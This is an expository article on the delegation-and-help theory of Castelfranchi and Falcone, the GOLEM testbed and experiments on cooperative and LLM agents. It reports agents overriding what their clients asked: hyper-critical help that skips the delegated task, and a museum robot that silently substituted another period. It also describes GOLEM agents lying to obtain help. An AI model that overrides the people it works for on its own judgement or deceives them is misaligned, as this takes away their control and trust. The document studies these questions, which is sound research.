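# Castelfranchi, de Rosis, Falcone and Pizzutilo on the personalities of cooperating agents

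## The theory of delegation and help

*Personality Traits and Social Attitudes in Multiagent Cooperation*, published in *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in 1998, is about how software agents with different personalities hand work to and help one another. In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that has goals and acts on them, alone or with others. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council, in Rome, wrote the paper with Fiorella de Rosis and Sebastiano Pizzutilo of the University of Bari.

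After researchers had begun to give software agents personalities, Castelfranchi and colleagues asked what a personality is and what role it plays in a cooperating agent. They define personality as a combination of traits and attitudes. Two agents with the same skills may differ in how readily they hand over work or how far they go beyond a request. Castelfranchi and colleagues call these lasting differences social attitudes, and they implemented them in a testbed called GOLEM.

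All four researchers wrote the first paper, *A Testbed for investigating personality-based multiagent cooperation* (1997), for a symposium in Aix-en-Provence that August. Castelfranchi, de Rosis and Falcone wrote the second, *Social Attitudes and Personalities in Agents* (1997), for a symposium at MIT in November.

The underlying theory is a little older and is the work of Castelfranchi and Falcone alone. In a 1996 workshop paper, *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling*, they complained that nearly all systems of cooperating programs rely on one agent committing to do what another requests, and that nobody had analysed this exchange carefully enough. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) gave two reasons for such an analysis. People often define an agent as something that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, which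 presupposes delegation, and the degrees of an agent's autonomy ought to follow from the degrees of delegation. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) restates the theory, with compact definitions, for a symposium on adjustable autonomy, where an agent's independence can go up or down with the situation.

### Tasks, delegation and adoption

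Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a delegated task as a pair, x = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. They keep the two together because they assume that an agent that delegates an action always delegates some result of it as well. They also assume that an agent that delegates only a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, possibly without knowing which.

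The theory uses two operators. Delegates(A B x) means that agent A, the client, delegates task x to agent B, the contractor, and Adopts(B A x) means that B adopts x for A. Both terms are broader than in ordinary use. A delegates when it needs or likes an action of B's and includes that action in its own plan, whether or not it has asked B to act. B adopts a goal when it has that goal because A does, and only for as long as A does. A contractor that would continue after the client lost interest is therefore pursuing a goal of its own.

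Since the definitions refer only to what the agents believe, want and intend, either relation can exist in one mind alone. The simplest case is weak delegation, in which A merely exploits something that B is going to do anyway. Imagine a passenger, A, who walks up to a closed train door behind another passenger, B, and waits (the example is not from the paper). The conditions are these:

- (a) A has the achievement of x as a goal. She wants the door open.
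- (b) A believes that another agent, B, has the power to achieve x. He can reach the button.
- (c) A believes that B will achieve x in time. If B is a cognitive agent, one with beliefs and goals, A also believes that B intends to.
- (d) A prefers to achieve x through B. This has a technical sense: A believes that she depends on B, either for x or for some broader goal that includes x.
- (e) A has the goal of achieving x through B.
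- (f) A has the goal of not achieving x herself, and holds it relative to (e). If she gave up on B, she would press the button.

Conditions (a) to (d) make up A's trust in B, which the paper calls the potential for relying on him. Conditions (e) and (f) are the decision to rely. A can trust B without deciding to rely on him, as when someone trusts the man in front to open the door but still reaches past him to open it. B's mind matters here only as something A has beliefs about, so the theory also allows delegation to things that have no mind, such as a door that opens by itself.

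*Delegation as a communicative act* defines delegation more narrowly, as something the delegating agent does by communicating with the other agent. By that definition, the silent passenger has delegated nothing. The wider definition has the advantage of showing what a request and an agreement add to delegation.

Before an agreement, A has the goal, believes that B is able and prefers to go through B, while B believes that he is able. Once they agree, a series of beliefs becomes mutual, meaning that each of them holds these beliefs, knows that the other does, and so on. The series includes everything in the weak case, and also that B believes he has the power to achieve x, believes that x is a goal of A's, intends to achieve it, and is socially committed to A to achieve it for her. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this strict delegation. It requires strict adoption, in which the helped agent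 knows of the help and accepts it, and together the two form a relation that they call a contract. If B walks away from the door, a passenger who said nothing has made a wrong prediction, but if she had asked him to open it and he had agreed, he would also have broken a commitment.

### How much the client leaves open

A client can specify a task completely, hardly at all, or anywhere in between. In closed delegation, the client specifies everything and expects the contractor only to carry out one or more elementary actions. In open delegation, the client hands over a complex or abstract action, or just a result to achieve, and the contractor has to work out the rest. The client can also leave open when to act. If the client says "stop the pump if you need to", the contractor has to decide what counts as needing to. The order "if the tank is full, stop the pump" includes a specific condition,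 but the contractor still has some discretion because it has to check the tank. The client and contractor may also interpret the same request differently, with one believing that the method was specified and the other that it was left open.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think ignorance about the world is a deeper reason for open delegation than laziness or lack of skill. Often nobody can specify a task fully in advance, because part of it depends on local and up-to-date facts that only the agent on the spot will have. They say that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own movements. A client who delegates an action openly therefore also delegates other types of action, such as searching for a plan or choosing between two. When the contractor knows only its own part of the plan, and the client does not know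 how the contractor will carry that part out, the two can complete a plan that no one knows as a whole.

Who checks the result is a separate matter. The client can check it, leave the check to the contractor or a third agent, or have nobody check. The choice may be explicit, or it may follow from the agents' roles or earlier dealings.

These choices determine a contractor's autonomy in one of the two senses the paper distinguishes. The other sense is self-sufficiency, in which B is more autonomous from A the less it depends on A for the resources the task needs. In the first sense, which concerns action, a contractor with executive autonomy decides only how to carry out a fully specified plan, while one with planning autonomy chooses its own plan for reaching the goal. The paper sets aside a third grade, goal autonomy, which would let the contractor have goals of its own. Within these limits,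 B's autonomy rises as A specifies the task less, gives up more of the checking or passes it to B, and leaves more decisions to B. A later paper, *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, adds the freedom to reopen negotiations and describes the adjustment of autonomy as bilateral, so either the client or the contractor can change the terms.

### Five levels of help

A contractor can respond to the same request in several ways, which Falcone and Castelfranchi sort into levels by how they relate to the client's plan. They illustrate the levels with diagrams and give no everyday example, so the one here is invented. Anna has a meeting in Milan at 11:30 tomorrow. She asks Ben, who arranges travel at her firm, to book her a seat on the 8:05 train, and she plans to order a taxi from the station herself. The action α is booking the 8:05, and the result g is that Anna has a seat that gets her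 to Milan in time.

| Level | What the contractor does | What Ben does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal help | Adopts exactly what the client delegated | Books the 8:05 |
| Overhelp | Goes beyond what the client delegated without changing the client's plan | Books the 8:05 and orders the taxi too |
| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results but changes the plan or action | Finds that track repairs will delay the 8:05, and books the 7:35 |
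| Critical overhelp | Does more than the client delegated and also changes the plan or action | Books the 7:35 and orders a taxi to meet it |
| Hyper-critical help | Adopts goals or interests the client had not considered, and so neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves its results | Sees that Anna has forgotten her daughter's school play tomorrow afternoon, books no train, and arranges for her to join the meeting by video |

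Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) added sub help to this list in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*. In sub help, the contractor delivers less than the client delegated. For instance, Ben might reserve the seat but fail to pay for it.

The boundaries between kinds of help depend on how the result is described. If Anna wanted the 8:05 specifically, perhaps because a colleague will be on it, then no other train achieves g, and booking the 7:35 is not critical help. Critical help would mean getting the same seat another way, such as at the station counter when the website is down. The definition refers to "relevant" results, and Ben can tell which results are relevant only if he knows something about the plan that the booking belongs to. He does not need this knowledge to give literal help. This is why the theory of help is also a theory of what agents must believe about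 each other, and why the 1996 paper had "agent modeling" in its title.

Philosophers have drawn the boundaries of help elsewhere. Raimo Tuomela's account, from 2000, requires that the helper intend to contribute to the other's goal and that the other accept the contribution. Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, drop both requirements. On their view a helps b towards some state of affairs φ when b tries to bring φ about and a sees to it that, if b tries, φ comes about. They write this as

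Eₐ(A_b φ → φ) ∧ A_b φ,

where Eₐ stands for "a brings it about that" and A_b for "b tries to bring it about that". In their logic whatever an agent brings about is true. The conditional inside the brackets is therefore true, b does try, and φ follows. Their main case is a father watching his one-year-old learn to use a spoon, ready to step in if the food misses. He helps even with the mouthfuls the boy manages alone.

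Falcone and Castelfranchi take a position between these two. Adoption requires the helper to take on the other's goal, but only the contract requires acceptance. The accounts therefore differ on which actions count as help. According to Bottazzi and Troquard, a footballer who accidentally deflects the ball into his own net has helped the attacker. Yet he did not adopt the attacker's goal. Hyper-critical help fits Bottazzi and Troquard's formula badly, because Anna is not trying to get to the school play and so Ben has no attempt to back up. Falcone and Castelfranchi can count his action as help because they let the contractor serve a client's interests as well as her current efforts.

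Arguments like these use definitions and test cases to show that a set of distinctions is coherent, for example that one agent can rely on another without any contract between them. Showing that agents cooperate better when they observe the distinctions requires measurement, and the 1999 paper reports no experiment. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2024) took measurements of this kind in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, comparing literal with critical help in a study of 84 museum visitors.

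### Conflicts between willing partners

Whenever Ben does something other than what Anna asked, his action appears to conflict with her goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such conflicts collaborative, since they arise from the contractor's wish to help more. Most are resolved at once, because Ben means well and Anna has usually entitled him to take this sort of initiative. Entitlement here means that both of them know she has committed herself not to oppose what he does or be surprised by it.

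Some conflicts persist because the agents lack coordination. Anna's plan may involve other people, and a change that Ben makes alone can interfere with their parts or duplicate them, so that two taxis wait at the station. Other conflicts come from disagreement about results. Ben believes that the 7:35 will get Anna there on time, but she has taken it before and knows that it won't. In both cases the help endangers the client's goals, but help can cause conflict even when it doesn't. If Ben's job does not include changing a superior's travel plans, Anna may object even to a better train. Castelfranchi and colleagues attribute this last kind of conflict to role and status, and say that an analysis of plans cannot fully account for it.

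The theory leaves out conflicts that come from a misunderstanding, from a contractor's wrong guess about the client's plan, or from the contractor's own interests. The second omission is a large one. Bottazzi and Troquard recall a Norwegian television commercial in which a jogger stretches with his hands against his parked car, near a cliff. A passing driver thinks he is trying to push the car over the edge, stops, and does it for him. A contractor who gives only literal help has little chance to make this kind of mistake. The risk is greatest with critical and hyper-critical help, which the theory treats as the deepest levels, because they depend on reading the client's purposes.

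Falcone and Castelfranchi admit that initiative has a drawback. The more an agent can solve problems and choose between alternatives, the less quickly and passively "obedient" it is, and the more likely its solution is to differ from what the client expected. They accept this because a tool that followed orders would be enough only for a client that could do the task itself but preferred not to. They consider it more important to help clients that lack the local knowledge, expertise, speed or physical skill, and an agent that waits for exact instructions is of little use to them.

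Obedience can also cause problems. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite Castelfranchi and Falcone on delegation, and add that delegation must assign authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. The 1999 definitions include a contractor's commitment but don't cover who is accountable for a failure. Tomašev and colleagues take the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a wide zone lets a small misreading of A's intent pass down the chain unchallenged. They want agents that can recognise and question ambiguous requests. They too argue for this without measuring it, and neither paper specifies how much initiative is right.

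Falcone and Castelfranchi suggest that the answer depends on trust, and that trust has more than one part. A client that trusts a contractor's skill in carrying out a plan, but not its judgement in choosing one, will do the planning itself and delegate the rest. In 1999 they had not yet connected their account of trust to the levels of delegation and help, or described how those levels should change during a task.

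## The GOLEM testbed and its agent personalities

A client can more easily trust a contractor's judgement if the contractor behaves consistently across tasks. Consistency is also one reason for giving software characters personalities. According to *Why to create personalities for synthetic actors*, the introduction to a collection of papers, designers lose direct control as characters and their surroundings become more complex, so they need something inside each character that keeps its behaviour within predictable limits. The introduction's other reason is that a personality makes a character interesting, because viewers can recognise it as an individual.

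Castelfranchi and colleagues built GOLEM to formalise different kinds of cooperation, implement them and experiment with them. They consider delegation and help the two basic elements of cooperation, and relate the forms of both to how autonomous and how cooperative an agent is. In GOLEM, they express these forms as traits or attitudes. Critical help, which in the theory is one possible response to one request, can therefore be an agent's usual way of responding in the testbed.

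### How attitudes guide decisions

An agent's attitudes affect whether it decides to act on its own goals or delegate them. They also affect how it decides to respond when another agent does something that concerns it, such as making a request.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that Anna and Ben are software agents, and that Anna needs a train ticket that she could book herself. If Anna delegates only what she cannot do, she books the ticket, and Ben's attitude makes no difference. If she delegates whenever someone else can do the job, she asks Ben. If he helps whenever he can, he books the ticket. If he helps only agents that cannot manage alone, he refuses when he knows that Anna can, but books the ticket if he wrongly believes that she can't.

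The result therefore depends on both agents' personalities and on what each believes about the other. Castelfranchi and colleagues outlined how to combine traits and attitudes into "reasonable" personalities, and how to create situations in which agents would interact in interesting ways.

### Inferring what another agent thinks

GOLEM's agents also use traits and attitudes to reason about each other's minds. In the example, if Ben knows that Anna delegates only when she has to, he can infer from her request that she cannot book the ticket, or at least believes she can't. He can infer almost nothing about her abilities if he knows that she delegates whenever possible. If he already knows that she can book the ticket, her request is evidence about her attitude to delegation.

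A client can exploit this kind of reasoning. *Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) is about agents that "strategically pilfer help", in the words of its subtitle. If Ben helps only those who cannot manage alone, Anna can get her ticket by pretending to need help. She has to know Ben's attitude to choose this lie, because she would gain nothing by it if he helped everyone.

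Even an honest request rarely has only one explanation, so it makes sense for Ben to treat his conclusion as more or less probable. Castelfranchi, de Rosis and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis in Believable Multiagent Systems*, took a Bayesian approach to the problem. A doctor making a diagnosis reasons from symptoms to a disease, and an agent making a cognitive diagnosis reasons from another agent's behaviour to the state of mind behind it. The basic tool of any Bayesian method is Bayes' rule:

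P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis about the other agent and E is the observed behaviour. P(H) is the probability of H before the observation, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards.

Some made-up numbers show how the rule works. Ben knows that Anna can use the booking website. He starts with equal probabilities for two hypotheses: that she delegates whenever possible, and that she delegates only when she has to. He thinks she would ask him with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, which isn't zero because something he doesn't know about might be preventing her from booking. When she asks, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If she asks again on another day, and the two requests are independent given her attitude, it rises to about 0.95.

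The conclusion is reliable only if the values 0.9 and 0.2 are accurate, and Ben's designer has to supply them or Ben has to learn them. If Anna's website account has been locked all week, her two requests have the same cause, and Ben would be wrong to count them as independent evidence. Ben could become confident that she is lazy when she only needs help.

### Personality as a set of priorities

Paola Rizzo, Manuela Veloso, Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta developed a rival model, in which an agent's goals determine how it helps. Rizzo worked at the same institute in Rome as Castelfranchi and Falcone. In *Personality-driven social behaviors in believable agents*, Miceli and Cesta (1997) represent a personality as a cluster of prioritised goals, with preferences among the plans for achieving them.

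Their architecture combines two existing systems. PRODIGY, a planning program, works out a sequence of actions that suits the character's personality and the context. RAP, an execution system, then carries out the plan in a virtual world, selecting how to perform each step based on the current situation. A helping character can thus interact with a user, and characters with different personalities can produce different plans.

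The two models would explain Ben's choice of train differently. In GOLEM, he could book the 7:35 instead of the delayed 8:05 because he has the attitude of a critical helper. In the goal-based model, he doesn't need a separate attitude towards help. He could book the 7:35 because he gives Anna's punctual arrival a higher priority than following her instructions, and with the opposite priorities he would book the 8:05.

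An explicit attitude seems easier for another agent to use, because it relates directly to how its owner will respond to a request. Priorities are harder to infer, since many different sets could lead to the same action, but they can explain why a character helps in one situation and not in another. A fixed attitude would need exceptions to account for this.

Priorities can also save the designer work. Rizzo (2000) contrasts an "author-based" method, in which the designer codes each character's behaviour by hand, with a "model-based" one, in which the designer supplies basic elements and a model generates the character's typical actions from them. Hand-coding takes skill and a lot of effort. Rizzo proposes using both methods in two phases, so that the designer codes less but keeps a good deal of control over the performance. The system can also create and store new behaviours while running.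 A case study applies the proposal to characters with goal-based personalities.

### An objection to the architecture

Mitrovic and Dautenhahn (2003), in *Social Attitudes*, describe the GOLEM group's 1997 work as closely related to the belief-desire-intention architecture. A program with this architecture chooses its actions by reasoning from what it believes, what it wants and what it has already decided to do. They report that Balzer (1997) and Guye-Vuillème and Thalmann (2001) find the architecture deficient for simulating social behaviour, but they do not give the critics' reasons.

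Their own simulation uses a much simpler kind of attitude. Small simulated robots move around an arena in which fixed objects stand for political issues, such as the market or tradition. Each robot's attitude to an issue is a number from −1 to 1. A robot approaches the object if its attitude is 1 and immediately turns away if it is −1. When two robots come close, they communicate, which can change their political types. Robots that started with mixed types tended to end up with one of three pure ones, but communication had no significant effect on the outcome.

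Attitudes of this kind are easy to observe and don't require the robots to have beliefs about one another. For the same reason, the simulation cannot represent much of what interested Castelfranchi and colleagues, such as a robot asking another for help or working out why the other refused.

The objection matters most if GOLEM is meant to model human cooperation, because such a model would have to account for people who help from habit or feeling, without first reasoning about anyone's plan. Software agents meant only to cooperate well do not have to resemble people in this respect.

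Getting the program to run would show that the definitions are precise enough for a computer to apply, and that changing an agent's attitudes changes what it does. It could also expose consequences that the designers had missed, such as two agents that each wait for the other to act. But it would not be enough to establish success in either role. To find out whether particular attitudes help a group get more done, researchers have to give the same tasks to groups with different attitudes and compare the results. Testing believability requires an audience, because Miceli and Cesta call an agent believable when an audience sees it as having the behaviour, attitudes and emotions typical of a personality. Their example plans can show that two characters help in different ways, but not whether people would see those differences as personality.

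## Experiments on helping attitudes in groups of agents

Several researchers have compared groups of agents that differ in how readily they ask for and give help, though none ran their experiments on GOLEM. They tested ideas related to the 1998 model, mainly whether a group does better when its members help one another at all, rather than how different ways of helping compare.

### Social agents and exploiters

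The earliest of these experiments predate the GOLEM papers and come from researchers who later developed the rival goal-based model. In *On helping behavior in cooperative environments*, Rizzo, Cesta and Miceli (1995) gave a basic definition of help that built on studies of how agents depend on one another. They also described a simulated environment in which agents could help each other and reported some preliminary results.

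In *Coexisting agents*, Cesta and Miceli (2001) report three later studies. Each agent has a fixed strategy for seeking help and another for giving it. "Social" agents both ask for help and give it, self-sufficient agents manage alone, and exploiters take help without returning it. Cesta and Miceli measure success by the performance of the whole system.

Each agent has a task that it must perform by itself and that requires no coordination, although help from others can affect how well it does. This makes the test demanding, because social agents cannot gain from tasks that require two agents, and any advantage must come from the help itself. The first study still found the social attitude more useful than self-sufficiency, and the second found that social agents could tolerate exploiters among them.

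The third study made helping risky, as Cesta and Miceli (1996) had done in an earlier experiment, in *Help Under Risky Conditions*. They varied the number of resources available, the threshold that triggers an agent's help, and the ratio of social agents to exploiters of different kinds, each of which could make generosity dangerous. When resources are short, for instance, a helper may give away something it will soon need. The social strategy was quite robust, with a few exceptions. The 2001 paper adds that some kinds of exploitation are more dangerous than others, and that the danger depends on the environment, so a share of exploiters that is harmless in one setting may do damage in another.

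A group can also tolerate exploiters while rewarding them. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) simulated a similar problem with aggression in place of help. In groups where every agent followed a norm that restrained attacks, average strength was 5,585, compared with 4,287 in groups that attacked blindly, and there were a third as many attacks. But when cheaters were mixed with agents that respected the norm, the respectful agents averaged 3,764 and the cheaters 5,973, which was more than agents averaged in groups where everyone followed the norm.

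### When helping gets in the way

In the simulations that Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström describe in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, an agent that accepts a request for help while it is busy drops its own task for good. An agent's willingness to help is the probability that it will accept a request.

Frasheri and colleagues varied this probability from 0 to 1 in groups of 10 and 30 agents. They also varied how often agents needed help, by making between 10% and 100% of the tasks depend on another task. An agent with a dependent task asked another agent for help. If it got no help, it tried the task alone, with about a 30% chance of success.

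When only 10% of tasks were dependent, groups that never helped completed roughly 30% of them. Groups that were willing to help completed more, without dropping noticeably more tasks. As dependence rose, agents abandoned more work. When every task depended on another, the completion rate was back at about 30%, and helping no longer brought any visible benefit. This is likely because a helper's new task could itself depend on someone else, so one request could set off a chain of interruptions. Group size made no clear difference.

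In another version, agents adjusted their willingness to help during the run. An agent that had dropped more than 70% of its tasks became less willing, and one that had dropped fewer than 30% became more willing. At low levels of dependence, adjusting worked better than a fixed willingness, and it worked best when every agent did it. Lasting attitudes like those GOLEM gives its agents may therefore serve a group less well than flexible ones. But a client would find it harder to predict whether a contractor with a changing attitude would help.

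### Helping those who help back

Frasheri and colleagues went on to study how helpful agents could avoid exploitation. They added a second probability, the willingness to ask for help. A helpful agent started with a willingness of 1 to give help and 0 to ask for it, and a selfish agent started with the reverse. Both probabilities then changed with circumstances such as the agent's battery level and recent success.

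Memory protects helpful agents from their neighbours' selfishness. Each agent records how often each of the others has accepted its requests, and averages these records to estimate how helpful the population is. If an agent with a poor record asks for help in an unhelpful population, its chance of getting it can fall to 0.1. In a helpful population, it first gets a few opportunities to improve. An agent with a good record receives more help in either population.

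A single helpful agent among selfish ones spent most of its effort on other agents' dependent tasks without this rule, but on its own tasks with it. The runs with the rule lasted three hours and the others one, so comparing proportions is safer than comparing totals. A selfish agent among helpful ones completed fewer dependent tasks once the others had learned to refuse it. It did well for longer in a group of 30 than in a group of 10, because each agent learned only from its own dealings. The agents would presumably have learned faster if they had warned one another.

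In groups split evenly between helpful and selfish agents, the helpful ones completed more tasks on average. They did worse than in mostly helpful groups, though, because they still chose partners from the whole population and so sent some requests to selfish agents.

Agents that help without conditions can also do well. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in which a language model makes each agent's decisions. Each agent has one of four dispositions. Universal agents help anyone, even those who exploit them, reciprocal agents help those who treat them well, kin-focused agents help only relatives, and selfish agents help nobody. Across 20 runs in four settings, the universal and reciprocal types survived most reliably and the selfish type did badly.

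Two features of this society favour helpers. Agents hunt more successfully together, so cooperation brings rewards that were absent from Cesta and Miceli's environment. Children also inherit their parents' disposition without mutation, so the selfish type cannot return once it dies out.

Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, allowed mutation. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent's genes were a short description of its personality, and a language model occasionally reworded a description to make it slightly more cooperative or more selfish. Cooperation evolved, but selfish and cooperative personalities repeatedly invaded the population.

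### Personality traits in language models

Other experiments give language models traits from the Big Five, a psychological framework that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, did this by changing the model's internal activity. They compared the activity of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, when prompts described its personality as 100% agreeable and as 0% agreeable. They then added a multiple of the main difference to the model's activity each time it generated a piece of text. They repeated this procedure for the other traits.

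The model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players served one year in prison if both cooperated and three years if both defected. If only one defected, that player went free and the other served five years.

Against an opponent that always defected, the unsteered model had a median cooperation rate of zero. Greater agreeableness raised this by 0.44, which Ong and colleagues count as a rise in exploitability. Against an opponent that played at random, agreeableness lowered the median rate of retaliation from 1.00 to 0.25. Agreeableness also made the model more honest. When the players could announce their moves beforehand, the share of the model's announcements that were false fell from 70% to at most 10%.

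When both players were agreeable, they served 60% fewer years in total than the unsteered pair. The largest possible reduction, from constant defection to constant cooperation, is 67%. But when Ong and colleagues compared each player's sentence with its opponent's, agreeable and conscientious players consistently did worst. These figures come from one model and one set of payoffs.

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026). They first gave each model a standard 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times. All three scored about 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.7. Each model then played 100 ten-round games in each condition against opponents with fixed strategies, with and without its own questionnaire scores in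 the prompt.

All three models cooperated more when the prompt included their scores. Judging by the reported F statistics, and leaving aside the effects of the opponent's strategy, including the scores explains about 12% of the variation in cooperation for GPT-3.5-turbo, 49% for GPT-4o and 10% for GPT-5. In the two older models, the increase came from games against opponents that always defected or played at random, and it lowered the models' payoffs. Each time a model cooperated with a constant defector, it scored one point less than if it had defected, and its opponent scored four more.

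GPT-5 was more selective. Without its scores, it often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. With its scores, it almost always cooperated with opponents that were cooperative or returned cooperation, but it cooperated with constant defectors hardly more than it had without them. Sakai and colleagues infer that newer models can become more cooperative without becoming so easy to exploit, although they ran statistical tests only on differences within each model.

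They also changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5, and agreeableness had the strongest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. Raising it to 5 made less difference, perhaps because the score was already near the top of the scale.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the models do more than match the word "agreeable" with the word "cooperate", because their choices depend on the opponent. The games at the lowest setting fit this argument less well, since two of the models played the same way against every opponent in those games.

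### From traits to attitudes

A Big Five trait is a broad tendency that shows in many kinds of situations, while an attitude to delegation or help governs a narrower decision, such as whether to help someone who could manage alone. Two equally agreeable contractors could still differ over whether to book Anna on the delayed 8:05 or the 7:35.

The prisoner's dilemma cannot be used to distinguish these contractors, because it involves no request, no task to hand over and no plan to change. The results therefore support only the 1998 proposal's claim that a trait can change how an agent cooperates. They provide no evidence about different forms of delegation or levels of help.

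*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closer to delegation, because its agents ask for help and respond to requests. Ten agents, all running the same language model, start with different pieces of information. Each has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. An agent loses nothing and earns nothing by sending a piece, but the agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

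Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked, always answered and always submitted finished work completed 204 tasks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that average and o3-mini 50%. OpenAI's o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 17%.

Yadav and colleagues then tested asking and giving separately by automating each in turn. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, but it reached only 15% when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them. The model could therefore ask for what it needed and finish its work, but it did not reliably help others. A 10% bonus for sharing information improved the performance of models with this problem.

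The results for o3-mini are less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary condition, but reached only 17% of the maximum when the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate, but the model's willingness to help may have depended on how many requests it received, and a single helpfulness score would not show this.

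Gemini 2.5 Pro had a response rate of 108% because its agents also sent useful information that nobody had requested. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, this is a simple form of overhelp. The task did not allow critical help, since each piece of information had only one correct value and a sender could not improve on the request.

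## Interface agents and robots that help people

When the client is a person, the quality of help depends partly on how that person feels about receiving it. Two of GOLEM's designers, Pizzutilo and de Rosis, turned to human clients in their work with Berardina De Carolis on interface agents, which are programs that help someone use a computer, often through an animated character on the screen. AAAI (2000), the artificial intelligence association, published their symposium paper, *Cooperating with Personality-Rich Interface Agents*, and a book chapter, *Cooperative Interface Agents*, followed in 2002.

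### Two sides of an assistant's personality

Designers gave animated agents personalities and emotions to make them believable and to build an empathetic relationship with the user. They usually based the personality on the Five Factor Model (the Big Five). Pizzutilo, De Carolis and de Rosis treat its traits as communication traits, and claim that a socially intelligent agent also needs cooperation attitudes. They built an animated agent that combines these traits and attitudes.

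If Ben were a character on Anna's screen, a communication trait would determine how he talks, while his attitude toward helping would determine which train he books when the 8:05 is running late.

| | Literal helper | Critical helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outgoing | "All done! You're on the 8:05. I hope the meeting goes well!" | "Good thing I checked! The 8:05 will be late, so you're on the 7:35." |
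| Reserved | "8:05 booked." | "8:05 delayed. 7:35 booked." |

Anna can tell from one message whether Ben is outgoing, but she takes longer to learn how he helps, because both kinds of helper book the 8:05 when the trains are running normally. An agent with only communication traits could seem to have a definite personality and still surprise her the first time a train was late.

The division has some overlap, because agreeableness is a Five Factor trait and also made language models more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

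The abstract of *Cooperative Interface Agents* describes the experience of building the agent and mentions open problems, but it does not mention any test with users. The agent is therefore evidence that one program can combine both sides of a personality, but not that users notice or prefer the combination. For some newer assistants, even the effect of the communication traits is unclear. Garg, M and DeLaPena observe in *Personality-Driven AI Agents* that little is known about how personality affects agents that write software.

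An assistant's personality also has to suit its user. A client who delegates only what she cannot do herself may want a contractor to do no more than she asks, while one who delegates whatever she can may welcome extra help. The same client may also want different things at different times. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people talked to a chatbot in situations that called for information, emotional support or appraisal, and could adjust its personality throughout. Their expectations varied with the situation and reflected different social roles, such as helper or guide. A designer who matched the personality to the user only at the start would miss this variation.

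Designers can also let users decide how readily an agent offers help. *Making Agents Less Annoying* describes such a control in Lumière, the project from which Microsoft's Office Assistant derives. Lumière used a Bayesian model of the user, and the control changed the probability threshold for offering help. Anna could use a control like this to get fewer interruptions, but not to choose between an assistant that follows her instructions and one that tries to improve on them.

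### A museum guide that changes the request

Falcone later used a robot to measure how people respond to that difference. In *Collaborative Autonomy* (2022), Cantucci and Falcone programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, as the assistant in a virtual museum. A visitor asks for a tour of a particular artistic period, and the robot decides how closely to follow the request.

The robot has a belief-desire-intention architecture. It stores beliefs about the user, other agents with an interest in the task, and its own physical state, along with a library of plans. It talks to the user to build a profile, then attributes to the user the beliefs and goals that best suit someone with that profile. These can include "active goals", which the user has not mentioned but may care about.

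The robot's disposition, a setting much like an attitude in GOLEM, limits how far it can go in helping. The "literal" level allows both literal and critical help, and the "over" level allows overhelp. The robot logs the beliefs it used and can later use them to explain its decision.

The pilot study used only the literal level. Nao asked each participant for a favourite period, periods of no interest and a preferred level of detail. The program also held the museum curators' view of each period's relevance, which depends on the originality of the works and their impact on the history of art. The robot chose a tour as follows:

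1. If the favourite period has the highest relevance, show it. Use the participant's level of detail if that is available, and the curators' level if not.
2. Otherwise, look for a period of the highest relevance in the same broad category, such as modern art, preferably with the participant's level of detail.
3. If there is none, look in a neighbouring category for a period at the next level of relevance.
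4. If that fails too, pick at random from the periods that the participant has not ruled out.

One participant asked for Cubism, but the robot offered Expressionism because both are modern art and the curators considered Expressionism more relevant. This was critical help if the participant wanted a rewarding tour of modern art, since the robot kept that goal and changed the plan, but not if the participant's goal was to see Cubist paintings.

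Of the 26 participants, 11 got the period they had asked for and 15 got another. They knew the robot would choose the tour, but nobody had told them that it might override their choice of period. After the tour, the robot asked how satisfied they were with its recommendation, given the period they had chosen. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.36 after literal help and 3.0 after critical help (p = 0.007).

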